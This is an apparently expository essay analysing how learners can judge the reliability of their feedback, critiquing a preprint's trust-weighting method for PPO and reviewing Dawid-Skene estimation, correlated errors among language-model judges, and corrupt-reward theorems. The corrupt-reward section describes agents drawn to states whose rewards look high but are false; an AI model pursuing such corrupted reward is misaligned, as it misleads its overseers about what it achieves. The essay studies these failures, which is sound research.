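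Such a learner could also get stuck if its early feedback determines how it interprets everything later. After a bad start, it might learn to dismiss corrections, much as the household learned from its first few strips to ignore the rest. A learner can reduce this risk by keeping its original feedback and reinterpreting all of it whenever its understanding improves. However, repeatedly retraining a large system would be expensive, and the learner still couldn't choose between interpretations that fit the entire record equally well. In a discussion of a later post, *Complete Feedback*, Demski makes a similar point that feedback only on which outputs should follow which inputs can never rule out every unwanted hypothesis.

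## Judging reliability from the learner's own dynamics

A learner could use signs in its own training to judge which feedback to trust, instead of relying on a teacher to tell it. For example, rewards that contradict one another might keep pushing a robot's policy back and forth. In the January preprint, Zhang and colleagues use such signs to set a trust weight for each experience. Their method can work only if misleading feedback disturbs the learner differently from faithful feedback, and most of the published experiments don't test whether it does.

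### How the Monitor-Trust-Regulator method works

The method runs alongside an ordinary learner. A *monitor* records how the learner's policy behaves, and a *trust estimator* converts this record into a weight *w* between 0 and 1. A *regulator* then multiplies each gradient by *w*, so each update changes θ to θ − η*w*∇L.

Zhang and colleagues call their version for reinforcement learning *self-diagnosis* and add it to PPO, the training method that Zhang later used for the walking robots. It works as follows:

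1. Every experience starts with a trust weight of 1, so the learner begins as ordinary PPO.
2. The monitor follows the policy at the state where an experience occurred, over the latest 50 updates, and calculates three descriptors. *Policy drift* is how much the probabilities of the actions change between updates. *Action consensus* is how consistently the policy prefers the same action. *Entropy variance* is how much the policy's uncertainty fluctuates.
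3. Every 1,000 steps in the environment, the trust estimator fits a *two-component Gaussian mixture* to the descriptors. This model assumes that they come from two overlapping bell-shaped clusters, and estimates the centre, width and share of each.
4. The estimator treats one cluster as "stable" and sets *w* to the probability that the experience belongs to it.
5. PPO continues with these weights until the next fit.

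Suppose the monitor used only policy drift. The mixture finds a stable cluster with 60% of the experiences, centred on a drift of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.005. The other cluster has a centre of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The weights are then:

| Policy drift | Trust weight |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 0.03 | 0.001 |

An experience from a state with a drift of 0.02 would change the policy 40% as much as usual.

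This calculation never compares a reward with the truth, and a two-component mixture will find two clusters in almost any data. Some feedback would probably fall in the less stable cluster and lose influence even if all of it were honest, and some would probably fall in the stable cluster and keep its influence even if all of it were false. Once the fit has converged, the average weight of the fitted experiences always equals the stable cluster's share, which is 60% in this example.

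### Why trust should be slow, soft and reversible

Zhang and colleagues want trust to change more slowly than the policy, because a single surprising reward may be only noise. They tried different intervals between fits and report that frequent fits made trust erratic, while infrequent ones made it too slow to respond when feedback reliability changed. The preprint gives no figures for this comparison.

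Trust should also be soft, meaning that the learner reduces an experience's influence instead of discarding it. If it discards an experience after an early misjudgement, it can't use that experience later. Third, trust must be able to recover, since a faulty sensor may get repaired. Finally, the learner must not confuse feedback that is noisy but right on average with feedback that is systematically wrong.

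How slow the published version is depends on what counts as an update, which the preprint doesn't specify. In each round of training, PPO commonly collects 2,048 steps of experience and then makes 320 gradient steps. The window of 50 updates covers about a third of a 300,000-step training run if an update is a whole round, but less than a sixth of one round if it is a single gradient step.

### Returns on HalfCheetah

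The main test uses HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forwards. Zhang and colleagues replaced each reward with probability 0.3 by a random value from the range seen in clean training. They ran five seeds and reported these returns:

| Method | Mean return | Standard deviation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 805 | 137 | 383 |
| PPO with trust based on policy drift | 837 | 78 | 711 |
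| PPO with trust based on drift and entropy variance | 854 | 103 | 634 |

The full method's 50-point advantage is small compared with the spread. If the standard deviations describe differences between five runs, the standard error of the gap is about 77, so chance could easily explain the advantage. Reliably detecting a gap this size would take about 90 runs of each method.

However, the numbers cannot all describe five final scores, because the lowest of any five numbers is at most two standard deviations below their mean. PPO's worst case is 3.1 standard deviations below its mean, and the full method's is 2.1. The preprint describes these standard deviations in one place as the spread across seeds at the final evaluation, and in another as statistics over the last ten evaluations. If the second description is right, they may partly measure how much each run fluctuated near its end, and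 we don't know how much the runs differed from one another.

Of the two trust-based versions, the one with entropy variance had a mean 18 points higher, but it also had a wider spread and a lower worst case. This comparison, too, is less favourable than the preprint suggests, since Zhang and colleagues credit entropy variance with "complementary stabilization". Neither version in the table includes action consensus. Zhang and colleagues also report that learning became unstable when they applied trust weights to PPO's forecasts of future reward as well as to its policy.

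A more basic problem is that these random rewards do not mislead the learner about which policy is best. Let *c* be the average of the random values. A policy with a true return of R has an expected observed return of

$$0.7R + 300c,$$

because every HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps and 30% of its rewards are random. The term 300*c* is the same for every policy. If *c* is zero, policies with true returns of 800 and 1,000 appear to earn 560 and 700, so the better policy still looks better. This corruption weakens the signal and adds noise, and a smaller learning rate or larger batches of experience might help just as much. The only comparison in the preprint is with ordinary PPO.

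### Corruption in some states but not others

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test in which random rewards appeared only when the robot was in a certain region of its state space, and it produced the strongest result in the preprint. Mean return was 1,914 (standard deviation 158) with the method and 1,054 (standard deviation 182) without it.

It is also a better test of persistent error, because this corruption can change which policy looks best. Suppose the random values average zero. One gait keeps the robot in the affected region and truly earns 2.0 per step, while another avoids the region and earns 1.6. The better gait appears to earn only 1.4, so the learner will prefer the worse one.

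A monitor that tracks the policy state by state has a better chance here because the false rewards are concentrated in particular states. When false rewards occur at random across all states, they come from similar states to the true rewards and should tend to receive similar weights.

Even so, it is unclear why the gain was so large. Zhang and colleagues recommend weighting only the policy updates, so the forecasts of future reward are still trained on the false rewards at full weight. Those forecasts help determine which actions look good, so the bias can reach the policy anyway. The preprint doesn't specify the affected region or give PPO's return on clean rewards, so we can't tell how much of the damage the method repaired.

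A useful control would shuffle the trust weights randomly among the experiences. If the shuffled weights worked as well, the benefit would come from learning more cautiously overall. The preprint doesn't include this test, or a run of the method on clean rewards to check whether it helps there too.

Zhang and colleagues report similar improvements on Walker2d and on a task where a robot arm pushes an object, but they give no figures. The method added about 4.2% to training time on HalfCheetah, so the extra time is not a serious objection to it.

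### What happened to trust during training

Three further experiments track the average trust weight on HalfCheetah:

| Feedback | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Correct at first, then 30% of rewards random for the middle 40% of training, then correct again | Fell during the corruption, levelled off, then recovered |
| Random noise with mean zero added to every reward | Rose gradually to a moderate level |
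| Every reward reversed in sign for the first 30% of training, then correct | Low at first, then recovered |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method lowers trust in misleading feedback, continues to accept feedback that is merely noisy, and can restore trust after a bad start.

The first two conditions are more similar than this suggests. In the first, the random rewards lay between −1 and 1, so they again left the ranking of policies unchanged. If the robot earns 0.8 per step, these rewards add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.48, almost the same as the 0.5 in the noise condition. The noise began partway through the first experiment and apparently lasted throughout the second. This difference in timing alone might explain why trust fell in the first and rose in the second.

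A simple loop could also produce the pattern of falling, levelling off and recovering. When a learner gives its feedback less weight, its policy changes less. The policy then looks more stable, which raises trust again. Suppose the policy's fluctuation is *kw*, where *k* measures the noise in the feedback, and trust is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+kw}.$$

With no noise, trust is 1. When *k* is 2, trust settles at ½, and when *k* is 12, it settles at ¼. It returns to 1 when the noise stops. The actual method is more complicated, but this version shows that a learner can appear sensibly sceptical with no information about whether its feedback is biased.

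Reversing the rewards does test systematic deception, since it makes the worst policy look best. But trust also started low and rose in the run with unbiased noise, so it may just be low early in training, when any policy changes quickly. The preprint doesn't report a run with correct rewards throughout, which would have settled this. It also doesn't report the robot's returns after the reversal ended, which would show whether the method helped the robot recover.

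Even a clear result here would be subject to the paired-worlds limit, because trust would fall just as far if the reversed rewards were correct.

Zhang and colleagues knew which rewards they had replaced, so they could have tested the method more directly by comparing the average weights of true and false rewards during the same period. They report only the average weight over all experiences. A change in that average works much like a change in the learning rate, and doesn't show that the method distinguished false feedback from true.

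### A belief that never settled

The preprint also includes a simpler test without a robot, in which a learner estimates a fixed hidden value from unreliable observations. The learner's belief converged on the true value with self-diagnosis, but without it the belief kept oscillating and repeatedly moved away from that value.

Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is necessary for learning the truth in the situations they study. But the failure that motivated their work was a learner settling confidently on a wrong belief. This learner never settled, so anyone watching its belief would have seen the problem.

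Smaller updates might also have stopped the oscillation. If a learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each observation, and the observations have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate will keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.23. Giving every observation a trust weight of 0.1, whether it is reliable or not, reduces this to about 0.07. The preprint doesn't describe the observations or the update rule behind its example, so we can't tell whether selective trust did more than shrink the updates.

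### Digits with the wrong labels

In supervised learning, Zhang and colleagues tested only the monitoring part of their method. They trained a small network to classify digits for 20,000 steps. For the first 6,000 steps they labelled every 3 as an 8 and every 5 as a 6, then used correct labels for the rest. They recorded the network's *predictive entropy*, which is low when the network puts nearly all its probability on one digit, but did not use it to change the training.

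Entropy fell quickly while the labels were wrong and stayed low after they were corrected. The network's final accuracy was about 98%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that its performance had recovered but its beliefs had not, and call this *epistemic lock-in*.

Low entropy is a strange sign of lock-in, because a network that is right 98% of the time should usually be confident. If it assigns 98% probability to one digit and 2% to another, its entropy is 0.10, compared with 2.30 for a uniform guess among ten digits. The low entropy during the first phase is also unsurprising, because calling every 3 an 8 is a consistent rule, and the network could learn to predict the wrong labels with confidence.

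Showing lock-in would require comparing this network with one trained on correct labels from the start. If the two ended up with the same accuracy but different entropy on 3s and 5s, the early labels would have left a lasting effect. The preprint does not include this comparison.

It does report that entropy could distinguish steps with wrong labels from steps with correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.81. Higher entropy is meant to indicate unreliable feedback. *AUROC* here is the chance that a randomly chosen step with a wrong label has higher entropy than a randomly chosen step with a correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

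The trouble is that all the wrong labels came first, and entropy normally falls as a network learns. Suppose a network receives only correct labels. Its entropy is unusually high for the first 3,000 steps, then fluctuates around its final level. Half of its first 6,000 steps will have higher entropy than the later ones, and the other half will be indistinguishable from them. The AUROC is

$$0.5\times 1 + 0.5\times 0.5 = 0.75,$$

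although every label was correct. If the initial decline lasted about 3,700 steps, the AUROC would be 0.81. A counter that recorded only the step number could separate the two phases perfectly.

The experiment would have been more informative if the wrong labels had come in the middle of training, or in several short periods, because entropy could then have indicated something other than how long the network had trained.

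### When internal evidence can work

For a monitor to be useful, misleading feedback must leave a trace over time that faithful feedback does not. In symbols, the two must lead to different distributions of the learner's training record:

$$P(\text{record}\,|\,\rho=1) \ne P(\text{record}\,|\,\rho=0).$$

If the two kinds of feedback are equally likely, the best possible monitor is right with probability (1 + δ)/2, where δ is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. This probability is 70% when δ = 0.4 and 50%, the same as guessing, when δ = 0.

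A longer record can make δ larger. Suppose one kind of feedback pushes a parameter by 0.1 on average at each step, the other has no average push, and both add noise with a standard deviation of 1. After one step, the expected squared changes in the parameter are 1.01 and 1.00, which are nearly impossible to tell apart. After 400 steps, they are 2,000 and 400, because steady pushes accumulate faster than noise. The choice of statistic also matters, because average pushes of 0.1 and −0.1 produce the same expected squared change. A monitor that ignored direction would therefore miss a reversal.

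The monitor also has to know which trace belongs to which kind of feedback. Reliable feedback can make learning less stable, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues assume. Suppose the true value is 0. Half of the readings come from an honest instrument with a standard deviation of 2, and half from a faulty one that always reads close to 5. Weighting all the readings equally gives an estimate of 2.5. If the learner gives the steady readings a weight of 0.9 and the scattered ones 0.1, the estimate rises to 4.5.

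This example fits the preprint's description of deceptive feedback as biased and low in variance. Trusting whatever looks stable makes the error worse when feedback is deceptive in this way.

Timing can help with a different problem, which is to separate random noise from real change. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, consider a learner that tracks how much reward some option gives. *Volatility*, written *v*, is the variance of the changes in the true value from one trial to the next. *Stochasticity*, written *s*, is the variance of the noise in each observation. The learner should move its estimate towards each new observation by a fraction

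$$\alpha = \frac{q+v}{q+v+s},$$

where *q* is its uncertainty before the latest change. Volatility increases this learning rate, because old observations go out of date. Stochasticity reduces it, because each new observation says less about the true value.

Real changes and noise both make the observations more variable, so variance alone won't separate them. But real changes raise the *autocorrelation*, the correlation between one observation and the next, because they carry over into later observations. Noise lowers it because it doesn't carry over.

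A short calculation shows how a learner could use this. Suppose the true value moves at random and both variances are constant. Let *d* be the change from one observation to the next. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(d_t) = v + 2s, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(d_t,d_{t+1}) = -s.$$

The covariance is negative because an unusually high observation tends to be followed by a fall. Given enough data, the second equation gives *s* and the first then gives *v*. Both series in this table have changes with a variance of 9:

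| Volatility | Stochasticity | Covariance of successive changes | Best long-run learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 | 0.39 |
| 7 | 1 | −1 | 0.89 |

The observations vary by about the same amount in both series, but their order shows that the learner should respond more than twice as strongly in the second.

Piray and Daw simulated a model that estimated volatility and stochasticity from observations as both varied. The model correctly raised its learning rate when volatility was high and lowered it when stochasticity was high. They also examined learners that could represent only one of the two. A learner that cannot represent stochasticity mistakes noise for real change, and they suggest that something like this may happen in anxiety disorders.

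*Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* simulates both mistakes, and in each case the learner adjusted its learning rate in the wrong direction. The learner that could not represent noise raised its rate as noise increased, and the learner that could not represent change lowered its rate as change became faster.

The Monitor-Trust-Regulator method may mistake the effects of real change for a sign of unreliable feedback. If a robot's leg is damaged, its policy may fluctuate while it learns to walk again, even though its rewards are accurate. The method may then reduce trust in those rewards and slow learning just when the robot needs to adapt quickly. To avoid this, the monitor would need to distinguish instability caused by real change from instability caused by unreliable feedback.

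The statistics that separate noise from change would not reveal a constant bias either. Adding 5 to every observation leaves the differences between observations unchanged, so it does not affect the estimates of *v* and *s*. If an instrument's bias wanders at random, its movements add to the estimated volatility. The learner will treat the instrument's drift as a change in the world and rely more on recent readings, even though the earlier ones may have been more accurate.

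Internal evidence is therefore most promising for intermittent faults that someone understands in advance. A designer who knows that a stuck sensor repeats the same value can program the monitor to detect exact repeats. Without such knowledge, the monitor may divide the feedback into two groups correctly but classify the unreliable group as reliable.

### How Zhang's position changed

In January, Zhang and colleagues required the evidence about reliability to come from within the learner, but they did not claim it would always be enough.

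In February, Zhang and Li argued that no internal diagnostic could detect the instrument drift they were studying. They called for governance outside the inference process, including records of how instruments and procedures change. They also want scientists to suspend inference whenever nobody can verify that the observations are still sound. This would prevent false confidence, but scientists can rarely prove that a long-running survey has no hidden bias, so applying the rule strictly could stop much useful work.

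Zhang and Li still proposed one warning sign that a learner could calculate for itself, growing confidence while its prediction errors stay large. But this also happens when nothing is wrong. In their simulation without drift, the posterior would keep narrowing, but the typical error in predicting the next observation would stay at about 1 because each observation contains new noise.

By October, Zhang argued that reliability "must be judged against external objectives as well as internal training dynamics". This is compatible with the January method if internal signs only suggest where to look, but it drops the earlier rule that the evidence must come from inside the learner. Neither the February nor the October paper cites the January method. Zhang also states that the October experiments on correcting errors do not test whether a system can discover an unknown error without access to the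 truth, which is the problem the January method was meant to address.

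## What outside evidence and assumptions make reliability identifiable

When two possible worlds produce the same feedback, a learner needs either new evidence, such as a reading from a second instrument, or an assumption about how its feedback goes wrong to rule one out. Most methods use both, and they fail when the assumption is false.

### Undoing a known error

The farmer who hears "yes" on 70% of mornings can work out how often it rains if the neighbour's error rates are known from somewhere else. Let *s* be the chance of a "yes" after a wet night and *f* the chance of a "yes" after a dry one. If *q* is the share of "yes" reports, the share of wet nights is

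$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

For a neighbour who is right 90% of the time on both kinds of night, this gives (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 75%. The farmer still can't tell on which mornings the "yes" was wrong.

The formula fails when *s* equals *f*, because the reports are then unrelated to the rain. When *s* and *f* are close, it magnifies small errors. Ten years of reports give *q* to within about 1.5 percentage points. Dividing by 0.8 gives a margin of about 1.9 points for *p*, but for a neighbour who is right only 55% of the time, the margin would be about 16 points.

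With more than two possible states, reports can be ambiguous even if each state produces a different pattern of them. Suppose dry nights lead to the reports "none", "some" and "much" 80%, 20% and 0% of the time, and nights of heavy rain lead to them 0%, 20% and 80% of the time. If drizzle leads to them 40%, 20% and 40% of the time, a month of drizzle looks the same as a month split evenly between dry nights and heavy rain. In *Frequentist Persuasion*, Sood and Best (2025) study people who learn from a record of past events. They show that imperfect feedback is good enough if there are as many kinds of feedback as states and the feedback distributions are linearly independent. This condition excludes the drizzle example because it prevents any state's pattern from being a mixture of the others'.

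The same idea would correct the drug trial in which a clerk records a tenth of non-responders as responders. An experimenter who knows the error rate can aim for a recorded response rate of 55% instead of 50%, and the Robbins-Monro procedure will then converge on the dose to which half of subjects respond. If the clerk's error rate is really 15%, it will converge on the dose to which 47% respond.

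Error rates can also change. If the neighbour's accuracy has fallen to 80%, a "yes" share of 70% means rain on 83% of nights, but the farmer, using the old accuracy, will still calculate 75%. The farmer can't detect this from the reports alone, because a change in the weather could have produced the same share.

### Comparing independent sources

If several sources make their mistakes independently, their answers alone can be enough to estimate each source's error rate. Dawid and Skene published a well-known method for this in 1979. It estimates the correct answers from several people's answers, scores each person against those estimates, and then uses the scores to improve the estimates.

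A simple case shows why this is possible. Three doctors read the same X-rays, half of which show a disease. Doctor A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 70%, but nobody knows the correct diagnoses. Each doctor is as likely to be wrong about a sick patient as about a healthy one.

First, convert each accuracy *p* into a score of 2*p* − 1, which is 1 for a doctor who is always right and 0 for one who guesses. The scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Next, count +1 whenever two doctors agree and −1 whenever they disagree. If their errors are independent, the average count is the product of their scores:

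| Doctors | Share of films on which they agree | Average count |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |

A hospital can observe the agreement rates without knowing who is right. To find A's score, it multiplies the two counts that involve A and divides by the third:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times 0.32}{0.24}} = 0.8,$$

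which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses this formula to combine imperfect sources of training labels, and *Shoring Up the Foundations* (2022) extends the equations to sources whose accuracy depends on the question.

The square root leaves the sign of the scores ambiguous. Scores of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 have the same products, so the doctors might instead be right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The agreement rates can't rule out this mirror-image world. The usual solution is to assume that most sources are better than chance. Knowing how common the disease is would also work, unless it affects exactly half of the patients. If 10% were sick, a doctor who was right 90% of the time would diagnose the disease in 18% of patients, while one who was right 10% of the time would diagnose it in 82%. *Universalizing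 Weak Supervision* (2021) uses known rates of this kind to handle sources that make different numbers of mistakes on "yes" and "no" cases.

The method needs more data than checking against correct diagnoses would. After 1,000 films, the margin of error for A's accuracy would be about 5 percentage points, compared with about 2 if the hospital had the correct diagnoses. Weak sources make the estimates much less precise. *Fast and Three-rious* gives an error bound that grows with the fifth power of 1/*a*, where *a* is the smallest score, so halving that score makes the bound 32 times as large.

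Comparison is less useful for constant offsets. If one bathroom scale gives 72 kg and another gives 70 kg, at least one is wrong, but the readings don't show which. More scales would help if their offsets averaged to zero, but not if every manufacturer set its scales to read heavy.

### When sources share their mistakes

Suppose doctors B and C trained at the same hospital and tend to miss the same subtle signs. They are still right 80% and 70% of the time, but both are now wrong on 12% of films, where independent errors would have made it 6%. Their agreement rises from 62% to 74%, and their average count from 0.24 to 0.48. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) writes this kind of dependence as an extra term added to the product of the two scores. A hospital that ignores the extra term will get these estimates:

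| Doctor | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 78% |
| B | 80% | 92% |
| C | 70% | 78% |

The best doctor now looks no better than the worst. A majority vote also suffers, falling from 90% accuracy to 85%.

With three sources, the hospital can't detect the problem, because three accuracies can fit these three agreement rates exactly. A fourth doctor would provide six agreement rates for four unknown accuracies, so some shared errors would leave no set of accuracies that fits all six. But an error that all the sources share might still go undetected. If several networks had learned to diagnose an enlarged heart from the view of the X-ray, and otherwise made independent mistakes, the method would accurately measure how well each one followed the view, not how well it diagnosed the condition.

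Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it counted the mistakes they shared with that model as correct.

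Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers are tempting, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that raw agreement should be interpreted with that in mind. This matters for explaining the similarity between models, but it doesn't help someone who relies on their votes, because a tempting wrong answer misleads the panel whatever makes it tempting.

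To express the loss, researchers often convert a panel into an equivalent number of independent judges. With *k* judges and an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could raise that number to at most about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

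Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the independent prediction. However, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and two thirds of the questions had medium or high human disagreement, so on some of them the models may have shared a reasonable minority opinion.

The problem persists in better models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

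Weaker judges can sometimes help because they make different mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok did better by themselves, at 93.3%, so more independent judges are only worth adding if they are also accurate enough.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a larger failure. When models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, which the paper presents as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. This seems too generous, because at least one of 15 models guessing at random among four options would be right about 99%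 of the time.

### A subset with trusted answers

A small set of cases with known answers can supply the error rates that the other methods have to assume. If the farmer's rain gauge covers only 100 nights and the neighbour was right on 90 of them, the neighbour's accuracy is between about 84% and 96%. Since 70% of the reports are "yes", the share of wet nights is then between 72% and 79%. The gauge readings also rule out the mirror-image world, in which the neighbour is usually wrong.

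The trusted cases must resemble the unchecked ones. If the farmer checks only summer nights, the neighbour's accuracy in winter remains unknown. The trusted answers also need to come from a source without the same bias, though they don't have to be perfect. When Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of their reference labels, the average correlation they measured between ten open-model judges rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. A systematic error in the reference labels could distort the estimate more, since it might make a shared mistake look correct.

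They recommend using trusted examples to identify which mistakes judges share and to choose a voting method before applying it to new data. In a test on eight factuality datasets, with 100 human-labelled examples for each, their procedure chose an ordinary majority vote every time, so the trusted examples served as a check on that method but did not improve on it.

Unchecked feedback can replace only some of the trusted answers. Kohli cites a 2025 theorem by Dorner and colleagues about language models that judge other models. If the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the trusted data an evaluator needs by more than half.

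Trusted labels also don't help a learner whose labels were already correct. In the X-ray study, checking the diagnoses against a specialist's opinion would have found no errors.

### Learning about a state from elsewhere

Everitt and colleagues prove their theorems about corrupt rewards for an agent that observes each state's reward only while it is in that state. If a corrupt state appears to offer a high reward, the agent never gets evidence to the contrary. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled feedback*, in which the agent can also learn about a state's reward while it is in another state.

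Suppose a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. The robot can visit the shower, the kitchen and the hall, and at most one of these places corrupts what it observes. In the shower, it observes that showering is worth 1. In the kitchen and the hall, it asks people and hears that showering is worth 0. If showering were really worth 1, both the kitchen and the hall would have to be corrupt, but at most one place can be. So the robot can conclude that showering is worth 0.

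This is how decoupled feedback avoids the paired-worlds argument. The partner world reverses the true reward but keeps every observation the same, so every place that gave the true reward for showering in the original world must be corrupt in the partner. With three viewpoints and a limit of one corrupt place, at least two places gave the true reward, so the partner world would have at least two corrupt places and exceed the limit.

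In general, let *q* be the largest number of states that can be corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time if, for each state, at least one of these conditions holds:

- the agent can observe its reward from a state known to be safe;
- the agent can observe its reward from more than 2*q* states.

The second condition works because at most *q* of the observations are wrong, and the correct ones all agree, so they form a majority. The proof also assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other. It uses an agent that moves at random, so the guaranteed time can be very long. With ten states, four actions and an average journey of up to three steps between states, the bound is about 49 million steps. An agent that planned its route could be much faster.

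Without a limit on corruption, reliability would again be impossible to identify, because the robot could not tell a house with no corrupt places from one where every place was corrupt in the same consistent way.

The limit is most plausible when the fault lies in the agent's sensors and depends on where the agent is. A person back in the laboratory could then carefully assess any state, and stories about what people value could also cover any state. Watching people act is less reliable because the agent learns mainly about states it could soon reach from its current one. But if the people in the kitchen and the hall both overrate showering, moving between rooms won't help. Their shared mistake creates the same problem as the language models' shared errors, and Everitt and colleagues accept that biased human evaluations probably need different assumptions.

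### Correcting an error that the experimenter chose

In October, Zhang tested how well outside evidence can correct a learner that has settled on a wrong belief. One test used the five-dimensional search in which the program preferred region A to the more remote region B. The true values averaged about 0.67 in the area tested around A and 0.73 in the one around B, where they peaked at 1.0.

Each run collected 332 noisy observations, 32 at the start and ten in each of 30 rounds. Zhang kept a run only if the program ended up ranking A above B and had found no other region better than A. Nineteen of the 20 runs qualified. Zhang then added a few exact values of the true function to each run, refitted the model and checked the ranking again:

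| Location of the new observations | 1 added | 2 added | 5 added | 10 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 of 19 corrected | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near region B | 13 | 16 | 19 | 19 |
| Starting at the centre of B | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

The random observations probably failed because they landed in the wrong places. A region that spans a fifth of the range in each of five dimensions fills only 0.032% of the space. Ten random points would have a 0.3% chance of hitting it, and about 9,400 points would be needed for a 95% chance.

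Zhang repeated the additions in the twin worlds described earlier, where the original observations are the same but A really is better. None of the additions changed the program's ranking, so it stayed correct in all 19 runs. A new observation near B could distinguish the two worlds because their true values near B were different.

The program's ranking of A and B improved, but its predictions for the rest of the space did not improve correspondingly. In one run, the ranking was right after one new observation, wrong again after two and right after five, so a single successful correction may not last.

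The second test used the image network that had learned to associate a small mark with cars. Zhang measured its *shortcut sensitivity*, the share of 9,000 non-car images on which adding the mark changed the network's prediction. This rose from 0.012 before training with the mark to 0.335 after. Zhang then retrained the network with a few extra images. About half were correctly labeled non-car images with the mark, and the rest were ordinary car images. The control used the same images and labels without the marks.

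| Extra images | Shortcut sensitivity with marked non-car images | Shortcut sensitivity in the control |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.198 | 0.247 |
| 50 | 0.101 | 0.248 |
| 200 | 0.058 | 0.257 |

With 50 extra images, the network's accuracy on cars also rose from 48% to 81%. The control group received the same number of correct labels, but only the marked images contradicted the rule "if it has the mark, it is a car". More correct labels without that contradiction made little further difference. Even after 200 extra images, the network still relied on the mark more than it had before the faulty training.

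These results are useful evidence about correcting errors, but they provide little evidence about discovering them. Zhang knew that A and B were the regions to compare, and had put the mark on the cars. The experiments also started from clear errors. Zhang had selected the 19 runs because they contained the wrong ranking, and chose the mark's strength partly because it made the network depend heavily on the mark. As Zhang acknowledges, finding the error in all 19 runs is therefore not a detection rate.

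### When nobody knows what to test

Checking a random sample of feedback against the truth requires no theory about where the errors are. If a share *f* of the feedback is wrong, about 3/*f* checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Six checks would have been enough for the maths problems Zhang used to train a language model, because 40% of the answers were false. Finding an error that affects one item in 1,000 would take about 3,000 checks, which may be too expensive if each one requires an expert or a laboratory test.

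Random audits also miss errors caused by what the data leave out. Zhang imagines a fire detector trained on photographs taken after the fire engines arrived. It might learn to look for fire engines and miss a fire that has just started. An auditor who checked the labels would find them all correct. Someone could instead edit fire engines in and out of photographs and see whether the detector's output changed. This comparison doesn't require correct labels, so a team could test hundreds of possible shortcuts this way, but they would find this one only if someone thought to test for fire engines.

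Deliberate exploration can reach regions missing from the existing data. Each attempt means giving something up, as the learner would have had to give up good payoffs to keep trying option B, and in medicine or engineering it may be dangerous. The amount of exploration needed also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, a region that spans a fifth of each range fills only about one ten-millionth of the space.

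If the feedback is corrupt, exploring at random may not reduce the damage. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent with many actions. One leads to an honest state worth nearly 1, and all the others lead to a corrupt state that appears to be worth 1 but is worth 0. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes acts at random will spend almost all its time in the corrupt state. If it chooses at random between the two good-looking states, rather than among the actions, it will be in the honest state half the time.

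This is the idea behind the quantilizers that Demski uses. Everitt and colleagues prove that a quantilizer loses at most about 6% of the maximum reward in the long run if at most one state in 1,000 is corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can stay in any state. It never learns which states are corrupt, and it gives up some reward even when none are.

Zhang and Li propose suspending inference when nobody can confirm that the instruments are reliable. They also want researchers to state what they assume about the stability of their measurements, alongside claims of statistical significance. They further propose regular audits, as well as alarms that go off when a result conflicts with outside evidence.

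Their simulation can show what suspending inference costs. Suppose a scientist must choose between stopping after 80 observations and continuing to 1,000. The typical errors are:

| | Stop after 80 | Continue to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No drift | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Drift of 0.002 per observation | 0.14 | 1.00 |

If the harm from an error is proportional to its square, stopping is better whenever the chance of drift is above about 1.2%. But the scientist would have to know the likely size of the drift to choose 80 as the stopping point, and would do better still by measuring a known standard. With 25 readings of the standard at the end, the scientist could estimate the final bias of 2 to within about 0.4.

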